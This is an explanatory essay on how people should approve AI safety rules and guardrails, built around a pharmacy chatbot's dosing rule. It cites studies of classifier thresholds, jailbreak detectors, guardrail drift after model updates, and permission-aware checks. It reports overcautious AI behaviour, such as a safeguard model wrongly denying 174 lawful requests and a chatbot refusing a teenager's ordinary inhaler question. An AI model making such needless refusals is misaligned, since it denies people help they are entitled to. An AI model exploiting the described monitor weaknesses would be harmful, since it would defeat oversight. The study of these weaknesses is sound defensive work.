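Models have more trouble with longer policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of up to 39 rules and asked them to name every rule each conversation broke.

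| Kind of policy | GPT-5.5 named exactly the right rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right rules |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule stands alone | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Some rules add exceptions or conditions to others | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| Rules also use invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The test is demanding because a conversation broke about six rules on average and one mistake meant the whole answer counted as wrong, so a model could fail it and still correctly block the conversation. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-safeguard-120b about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.5. Still, an approver who asks for exceptions for parents and for people with long-term prescriptions should also ask for tests of those exceptions.

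### What a threshold does to 100,000 messages

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 500 break the dosing rule. Recall is the share of those 500 that the classifier blocks. The false positive rate is the share of the other 99,500 that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of all its blocks that are right. The engineer offers the approver two thresholds:

| | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 0.9 |
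|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.3% |
| Rule-breaking messages missed | 25 | 75 |
| Harmless messages wrongly blocked | 995 | About 300 |
| Precision | 32% | 59% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier blocks 1,470 messages a day, and about two-thirds of those blocks are wrong. The share is this high because harmless messages are so common that 1% of them outnumber all the messages that break the rule, not because the classifier is broken.

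Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 50 misses and prevent about 700 wrongful blocks each day. The 0.8 threshold is better if a miss does more than about 14 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If most misses would give a child a dangerous dose, and most wrongful blocks only send an adult to a pharmacist, the approver should probably keep 0.8. If many of the wrongly blocked customers need help quickly and give up, she might choose 0.9. The engineer's training doesn't make him better at this judgment than the clinical safety lead.

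Doctors face the same kind of choice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that a threshold should rest on medical rather than statistical reasons. For a model that estimates the risk that a tumor is malignant, clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each cancer found, while a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5. Evidently, experts who understand the consequences can disagree widely about how to weigh them.

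The comparison isn't easy for other people either. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a study in which people compared classifiers by their errors. Diagrams helped, but participants still found it hard to weigh misses against false alarms.

A single accuracy score would hide the choice. The classifier is right about 99.0% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 99.6% at 0.9, while a classifier that blocked nothing would be right 99.5% of the time. An approver who looked only at accuracy would prefer no classifier to one set at 0.8, which catches 95% of the dangerous questions. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) notes that common performance measures treat false alarms and misses as equally bad, and recommends stating this assumption openly.

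### Where the figures come from

The approver can make this choice well only if the figures are right. They usually come from a test set, a collection of messages with known correct answers. If the engineer who proposes the threshold also chose the test set, it may leave out the same cases he overlooked when he built the classifier.

Precision also depends on the share of test messages that break the rule. If half of them did, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 32% in real use. Recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, as long as the messages in each half resembled real messages of the same kind.

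They often don't. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreak attempts on four openly available language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless instructions from a curated collection, then tried the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the language model. With only 200 instructions, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but it is unlikely to have raised it to 27%. If the pharmacy's false positive rate were wrong by the same factor, the classifier would block between 2,300 and 5,400 harmless messages a day instead of 995.

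Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but it also exposed gaps in what the detectors caught. On one model, the same detector caught an average of 74% of attacks across twelve kinds, but only one in 500 of one kind. Overall recall can hide a similar gap at the pharmacy. If 25 of the 500 rule-breaking messages are about insulin, a classifier can miss all 25 and still have 95% recall.

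Test sets may also contain too few cases. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on 300 harmless messages. If its true false positive rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting that result. So the test can't comfortably rule out a 1% rate, which would mean 995 wrongful blocks a day. Rare dangers are even harder to test. A classifier that catches all ten questions about lethal doses in a test set might still miss a quarter of such questions in real use.

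Published results can have the same weakness. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42%, based on one mistake in 238 harmless messages. That result is compatible with a true rate of 2%. An approver can spot this without knowing statistics if she asks for the counts as well as the percentages.

Figures that were right at approval can also become wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in nine other comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The usual measure of how well a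 classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

A separate classifier that reads only the customer's message would not have this particular problem. But if the pharmacy's classifier used the chatbot's activations, an update to the chatbot could raise wrongful blocks from 995 a day to about 15,000 while the approved threshold stayed at 0.8. In the first half of Shire and Kim's comparisons, resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target without new labels.

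The pharmacy's logs alone don't show the error rates. They might record 1,470 blocks yesterday, but not which were wrong or how many dangerous questions got through. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) explains that estimating those rates requires examples with known answers or a sample that someone has judged independently.

### When permission decides the answer

Some rules depend more on who has permission than on what a message contains. Suppose the chatbot can reorder prescriptions. It should accept a request from a carer whom the patient has authorized, and refuse the same request after the patient withdraws that authorization. A classifier that sees only the words of the request can't distinguish the authorized request from the unauthorized one.

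In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (October 2026), Jing, Chen and colleagues tested whether guardrails, the automatic checks that companies place around AI systems, account for such differences. They wrote 50 scenarios. Each placed one action, such as issuing a refund, in two situations where it was allowed and two where it was forbidden. Three security specialists independently labeled the 200 situations, and all three agreed on 186. A guardrail that always approved or always refused would be right in exactly half of the situations.

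The main test used 160 of these situations. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, approved all 80 permitted actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, as expected, since a refund contains nothing harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the authorization policy, got all 160 right, and so did the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B.

The researchers then used 1,215 requests under formal access policies. Of these requests, 767 were lawful, and gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of them, including an employee's request to view an expense she had submitted herself. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten.

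Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. As a second reviewer, gpt-oss-safeguard rejected that request, but also 171 lawful ones that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. Sah and Stiglitz predicted this kind of trade-off for two approvers in a row. The second reviewer is worthwhile here only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong denial. That may be true of transferring a company's savings, but probably not of viewing an expense claim.

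A guardrail can also look safe because it is broken. In one version of the test, a smaller model had to return its decision and supporting evidence in a strict format. No forbidden action went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. The other 58 failed because the software couldn't read the model's answers, and only 10 of the 80 lawful requests got through. An approver who saw only the number of forbidden actions allowed might have thought the guardrail was perfect. When the researchers forced the model to use the correct format, the guardrail still stopped every forbidden action and allowed 71 lawful ones.

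These were single decisions with fictional people and simulated money, and the scenarios may be clearer than real disputes about permission. The results still give an approver good reason to ask how many lawful requests a guardrail completes and how often it fails to reach a decision.

### Why some policies have no perfect guard

An approver cannot always avoid these errors by demanding a classifier that makes none. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) published a proof in November that for some policies, no such classifier can exist. They assume that a language model can produce any finite text. A perfect guard would block every text the policy forbids and pass every text it allows. They show that such a guard exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether it breaks the policy.

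Suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a particular text breaks the policy. They can search through prompts until the model produces that text, then see whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any text, so the guard and the search together form the required algorithm for deciding whether a text breaks the policy. Conversely, anyone who has such an algorithm can use it as a perfect guard.

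For some policies, no such algorithm exists. One example is a rule against writing any program that would delete a customer's files. Someone could write a program that runs a second program and deletes the files only if the second one finishes. To classify it correctly, the guard must determine whether the second program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Under such a policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many allowed texts.

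The theorem doesn't imply that guards make mistakes often. The infinitely many texts they misjudge could all be ones that hardly anyone will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks allowed texts as rarely as one likes. It could pass a long but finite list of allowed texts that covers nearly all allowed use, and block everything else. Such a guard exists, but no general method can build one for every case. A company therefore can't use the theorem to excuse a classifier that blocks 15% of harmless messages, nor can critics cite it as proof that classifiers are useless.

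Software can enforce some rules perfectly. For example, it can check exactly for a list of banned phrases. If a model's answers have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, although it may be impractical to find. Software can also enforce a ban on particular actions if it can check every action beforehand and block it. The pharmacy's ordering system could check the record each time and refuse the chatbot's orders for sleeping tablets on any account without a verified adult. This would enforce the rule about the record perfectly, but it wouldn't stop a teenager who had borrowed a parent's account.

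For policies that no guard can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend writing down an acceptable rate for each kind of error, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker that this rate assumes, and who will review the mistakes. This would also help with the dosing classifier. A promise that it will never let a child receive dosing advice is not a realistic standard. If the classifier were instead allowed to miss at most 25 of every 500 rule-breaking messages and block at most 1% of harmless ones, the approver could check both limits on a recent sample of customers' messages and refuse the classifier if it exceeded either.

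## What makes an approval more than a signature?

An approver who receives only a draft can do little more than read it and sign. She can judge the rule better if she also has cases to decide, a list of the decisions it would change, and results from a trial on real traffic. Preparing these takes work, which is wasted if the author can release the rule without her approval.

How much of a change's effect an approver can see depends on the kind of rule. Software can compare how two versions of a formal access rule treat every possible request, but it can only sample the effects of changing a sentence in a system prompt.

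### Test cases from someone other than the author

The pharmacist who overlooked asthma inhalers when he drafted the dosing rule would probably leave them out of its test cases too. A colleague who works at the counter and hasn't read the draft could list the questions teenagers ask and the answers they should get.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing rules with an independent reference can reveal errors that a system's own checks miss. In the system it describes, a language model turns written requirements into access rules, which determine who may do what in a computer system. A reviewer, either a person or a model, approves the meaning of each requirement, and software uses the approved meanings to build checks for the finished rules. The system finished 197 of 200 sets of requirements, and all 197 results passed their own checks. But 19 were wrong when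 compared with reference rules that the researchers had prepared separately. In each case the fault was in the checks, most of which required access that the reference rules denied.

Writing forty cases at ten minutes each would take the pharmacist's colleague most of a working day. If the author can see them all, he may write a rule that handles those forty and little else, so the company should withhold some from him. The colleague may also have blind spots, especially if she trained with the author.

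### Deciding before seeing the author's answers

The author's answers can influence an approver as easily as his draft can. The nurses in Sydney had instructions to check medicines independently but almost always gave each other hints. Software can prevent this by hiding the author's answers until the approver has submitted hers. If their answers differ, either the rule's purpose is unclear or one of them has misunderstood it, and the policy owner can settle the question before anyone argues about wording.

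We lack direct evidence that this improves safety rules. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, where 20 expert moderators labeled 50,000 posts over five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo their work unless agreement exceeded 95%. Blind checks on a sample are evidently practical for a company, but these figures don't show how many mistakes the checks prevented.

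At two minutes a case, the pharmacy's safety lead would need 80 minutes for forty cases. Her answers would show what she wants the chatbot to do, but not whether it will do it.

### Comparing access rules completely

Suppose the pharmacy also has a formal rule about who may reorder a prescription. The rule depends on a few recorded facts, such as the customer's age and whether the patient has authorized a carer, so software can compare the old and new versions for every combination of those facts. The approver needs to see which requests the new version allows that the old one refused, and which it refuses that the old one allowed. If there are no such requests, the two versions are equivalent.

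*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Margrave, a program that lists how an edit to a set of rules changes who has access to what. In the paper's example, a university's rules let faculty assign students' grades, and a careless author gives new teaching assistants the same rights. Margrave lists eight changes that grant access, four of which involve external grades, which only faculty should assign. An approver could notice this mistake in the list without first writing down what the rules must guarantee. After the author corrects the rules, the list contains only changes involving internal grades. Fisler and colleagues built the example themselves and did not test whether real approvers notice such mistakes.

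The program can also produce a concrete case where two versions of the rules differ. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* compares two versions of a conference's rules and finds a reviewer assigned to a paper despite a conflict of interest. Only one version lets that reviewer read the paper.

Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services, allows similar comparisons. Software translates both versions of the rules into mathematical formulas and searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that such checks took about 75 milliseconds on average.

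Even a change meant only to make rules easier to read can alter decisions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing app whose rule lets people see their own photos and everyone's public ones. A developer splits the rule into three and puts the ban on viewing private photos in a separate rule. In Cedar a ban overrides any permission, so people can no longer see their own private photos. A comparison of the two versions labels the new one "Less Permissive", a difference that a reader could easily miss.

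An approver also needs to be able to understand what she is approving. The system in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) replaces identification numbers with descriptive labels and asks the policy owner to approve or reject each change. Owners whose rules stay the same receive no request.

Even a complete comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. Vatsa and colleagues describe an app in which band members may download an album. If the app's records mark people only as "band member", without naming the band, a member of any band can download it, and no later check will detect the error. The pharmacy could make the same mistake by marking some accounts "carer" and letting every carer reorder medicines for every patient.

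Someone also has to write the rule in a formal language, though AI has made this easier. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that translates plain-language rules into the formal language Cedar and applies them whenever an AI agent tries to use a tool. AWS says the service also looks for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. An approver who reads only the plain-language sentence would not be approving the rule that takes effect, so she should also see the list of changed decisions.

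### Sampling the changes in a natural-language rule

The dosing rule applies to every conversation a customer could have, and a language model interprets it each time, so no software can list all the decisions that a new wording would change. But the pharmacy can replay 10,000 stored conversations under the old and new wordings and list the ones where the chatbot's decision differs.

Some of those differences will be noise, because a model can decide the same question differently on two occasions. Replaying the old rule twice gives an estimate of how many. If 1% of decisions differ between those two runs, and 3% differ between the old rule and the new one, perhaps a third of the listed changes are unrelated to the wording.

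A replay can also miss rare dangers, though the colleague's written cases can cover some of them. The approver can read 300 changed decisions in an afternoon but might only skim 3,000, so the pharmacy should group a long list by medicine and have her read a sample from each group.

### Changing precedents instead of wording

A company can avoid some arguments about wording by storing decided cases and having software apply them. Lu and colleagues built such a system, CaseLaw, for Xiaohongshu. It summarizes each new post, keeps suspicious phrases word for word, and finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000. Each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is, a person decides. To change the policy, staff relabel stored cases without retraining the models or rewriting a prompt.

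The researchers tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, with four levels of risk. A policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's average recall across the four levels was 83.9% before the revision and 82.8% after it. A rival method also had an editable library of examples but used a trained classifier to make the decision, and its recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. They also tested CaseLaw on other harmful content, such as violent and sexual prompts, but tried a policy change only on these posts, so CaseLaw may not adapt as well in a chatbot.

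An approver can judge a relabeled case more easily than a new adjective in a rule. The pharmacy could store the conversation with the sixteen-year-old asthmatic, change its label from "refuse" to "answer", and record the reason. But the new label also affects every message similar to hers, and the approver can't see which messages will count as similar. A question about steroid tablets for asthma might be close enough to get an answer. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can outweigh better ones and amplify a labeling mistake.

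Large revisions also take a long time to check. If a fifth of a 40,000-case library needed new labels, an approver who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 67 hours.

### Trials that only log

In a logging trial, the new rule runs on live traffic without affecting anyone. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this for its agent rules. The software evaluates every request under the trial rule, enforces only the active rules, and counts the requests where the trial rule would have changed the decision. Staff can then make the trial rule active without rewriting it.

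AWS recommends choosing a classifier's threshold by logging scores for days or weeks, then classifying by hand a sample of items with high, low and middling scores. In AWS's example, staff try a threshold of 0.7 and then make 0.65 active. The trial's count of changed decisions applies only to 0.7, so an approver should ask for a new count at 0.65.

A trial can mislead in other ways. AWS evaluates each trial rule separately from other trial rules, so the counts won't show whether two of them interact badly. A count that stays at zero means only that the rule wouldn't block current traffic. The trial also can't show how customers would react. A teenager might rephrase a refused question and get the dose on the second attempt, but in a trial the chatbot never refuses him.

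Trials suit classifiers better than system prompts. To try a new prompt, the pharmacy would have to generate a second, hidden answer to each message, which roughly doubles the cost. Once the two answers diverge, the customer keeps replying to the one he saw, so later comparisons are less informative. During any trial, the old rule's faults still affect customers.

### Making software enforce the split

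These materials are useless if the author can publish without an approver, as an xAI employee did in February 2025. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski et al., 2026) specifies a way to prevent this for the documents that AI agents consult, including prompts. In its "governed" mode, nobody may publish a version they wrote, even if they have a reviewer's rights. The software applies this rule when a document's status changes, so people can't avoid it by altering the interface or writing their own program.

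The protection is off by default, so the system approves new documents automatically until someone changes one line of configuration to turn on the governed mode. A company would have to control who can edit that line. Sulpovar and colleagues leave impersonation and reviewers who approve misinformation to other safeguards. Their experiments test whether AI retrieves outdated documents, and they provide no evidence that the publishing rule leads to better ones. The rule also prevents a team with only one qualified reviewer from publishing anything that person writes.

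An approval should also apply to one exact version. GitHub dismisses its AI reviewer's approval if anyone adds changes afterwards, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

### Emergencies and low-risk changes

The lock needs an emergency exception so that one engineer can restore an approved version or add a temporary restriction. If the restriction expires after, say, 72 hours unless an approver accepts it, a forgotten review can't make it permanent. AWS also lets staff switch an active rule back to logging, which quickly stops one that blocks everyone. But the same step can switch off a safeguard, so reversing a rule isn't always the cautious choice.

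Staff may start calling routine changes emergencies or keep renewing temporary changes. If a quarter of changes bypass the ordinary process in these ways, that process is probably too slow.

Fully reviewing every small change can leave approvers with too little attention for the risky ones. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many agents working at once will generate more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. Lighter approval for low-risk rules would save attention for riskier ones, provided the company judges risk by a change's effects and not its length. If software proves that the old and new versions of an access rule are equivalent, the approver only needs to check quickly that the new one is readable. A change to a system prompt might also qualify for lighter approval if the results of all important test cases stay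 the same and the replay shows only the usual noise.

An author could get around such a limit by splitting a large change into ten small ones. The company can prevent this by comparing each new draft with the last fully reviewed version, so that small changes add up.

### When AI writes or reviews the rule

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a program that uses AI to extract rules from a company's design documents and code. The program turns the rules into prompts for models that screen an AI agent's inputs and outputs. Security engineers then approve the prompts, reject them or request changes.

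The best of four models found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified for a human resources application, and 19% for a security application. GPT-4o, following the generated prompts, made the right decision in about 70% of test cases. These models are old, and current ones should do better, but the low share of rules found suggests a lasting difficulty. An approver who checks only the rules in a draft will not notice that one is missing. The engineers requested changes to both sets of prompts and deployed them after minimal edits. Those requests show that they read the drafts, but not that they noticed what was missing. An approver can guard against such omissions by listing the rules she expects before she opens the draft.

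Companies can also use AI as the reviewer, although two models may make the same mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *AutoCedar*, in which a language model produced correct access rules in 178 of 200 cases when the requirements were broken into small approved pieces, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. All 19 wrong results among the finished cases came from misunderstandings that had passed review. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, so a model presumably approved those misunderstandings. If a model reviewer keeps objecting to the system's interpretation of the requirements, a model from a different family settles the dispute. This can't help when the author and reviewer misread a requirement in the same way, because the reviewer won't object.

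A company can measure how often two models miss the same faults. Suppose each model misses 20 of the same 100 known faults. If their errors were independent, they would have about 4 misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second model catches only 5 of the 20 faults that the first one missed, and the company might do better to pay for a human reviewer.

When a person asks an AI for a draft, it may be unclear who the author is. GitHub treats the person much like an author. Under its *Review output from Copilot*, someone who assigns a task to GitHub's AI agent can review the result, but their approval doesn't count toward the number a project requires, so another reviewer must approve it. This is sensible for safety rules too, because the person who wrote the request chose the goal and would probably overlook whatever the request left out. If the safety lead asked a chatbot for a new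 dosing rule and then approved it, nobody else would have checked what she asked for.

Since September 2026, projects have also been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer give one of the required approvals. A company that does this for its system prompts should decide whether the AI may approve drafts it wrote, and who is accountable if it approves a bad one.

### Measuring approvers

Approval records show who signed, but not whether they paid attention. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a person who faces "a wall of context under time pressure" may provide only a rubber stamp. They did not test this in an experiment.

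The most direct test is to plant known faults in some drafts and count how many the approver catches, as Braz and colleagues did with computer code. The test also needs sound drafts, since an approver who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If she catches 14 of 20 planted faults, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%, so a company can tell a careful approver from a careless one but can't rank two good ones.

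A draft with planted faults could harm a customer if it were installed, so the release software must block it. Approvers should know that such tests happen, even if they don't know when. Whoever plants the faults will choose ones they can imagine, so a good score is little evidence that approvers would catch dangers nobody has thought of.

Ordinary records are cheaper but harder to interpret:

| Measure | What might be wrong | Why it can mislead |
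|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts rejected or changed | An approver who never objects may not be checking | The drafts may be good, or the author may have fixed them after an informal talk |
| Review time | Four minutes is too short for a 40-page policy | An open document doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| Approved rules later reversed because of a fault | The approver may be missing problems | Some faults never come to light, and others weren't visible at the time |

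None of these measures should become a target, because an approver whose bonus depends on rejections will find reasons to reject. Instead, the company could have another qualified person review a sample of approved and rejected drafts without knowing the original decisions.

### One approval from start to finish

The pharmacist proposes an exception to the dosing rule so that the chatbot can explain the instructions on a customer's prescribed inhaler. He attaches the conversation in which the chatbot refused to help the sixteen-year-old. The head of pharmacy services, who owns the rule, writes down the purpose: teenagers should be able to understand the label on an inhaler they already use, but the chatbot should not choose a dose for them.

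A colleague at the counter who hasn't seen the draft writes 40 questions. The pharmacist and the safety lead answer them separately and agree on 36. Their most serious disagreement is about a fifteen-year-old who can't catch his breath and whose inhaler isn't helping. The pharmacist would have the chatbot explain the label, while the safety lead wants it to tell the boy to call an ambulance. The policy owner agrees with the safety lead and sends the draft back for the pharmacist to fix, because if she wrote the new line herself, somebody else would have to approve it.

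The engineer replays 10,000 stored conversations. Two runs under the old rule differ in 40 decisions, and the old and new rules differ in 160. The safety lead reads all 160 in under three hours. They include these:

| Customer | Old rule | New rule | Safety lead's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old asks what "two puffs" on her inhaler's label means | Refuses | Explains the label | Correct |
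| A 14-year-old with asthma asks how many steroid tablets to take | Refuses | Gives a dose | Wrong, because the exception covers only inhalers |
| A mother asks about the label on her son's inhaler | Answers | Refuses | Wrong, because she is an adult |

The mother gets a refusal because the draft mentions only inhalers prescribed for the customer, and the inhaler was her son's. The pharmacist rewrites the exception. A new replay and the forty questions show that both problems are gone.

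The wording alone would change little, because the classifier still blocks most questions about inhalers. The engineer retrains it and runs the new version for two weeks in a trial that only logs its decisions. It would have let through 130 messages that the old one blocked, and blocked 20 that the old one let through. The safety lead finds three among the 130 that ask about sleeping tablets as well as inhalers. She tests them on the chatbot with the new prompt, and the chatbot refuses to give a dose each time. She accepts the classifier but adds the three messages to the permanent test cases.

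She then approves the exact wording, classifier and threshold. The software won't let the pharmacist or the engineer publish their own work, and any edit cancels her approval. A second engineer confirms that the installed version matches the approved one.

The approval has taken about three weeks, including eight hours of the safety lead's time. A month later, she reads the conversations in which a pharmacist answered a question the chatbot had refused. Several are from teenagers asking how to use an allergy injector, a case nobody had included in the forty questions, so the pharmacist starts another draft.
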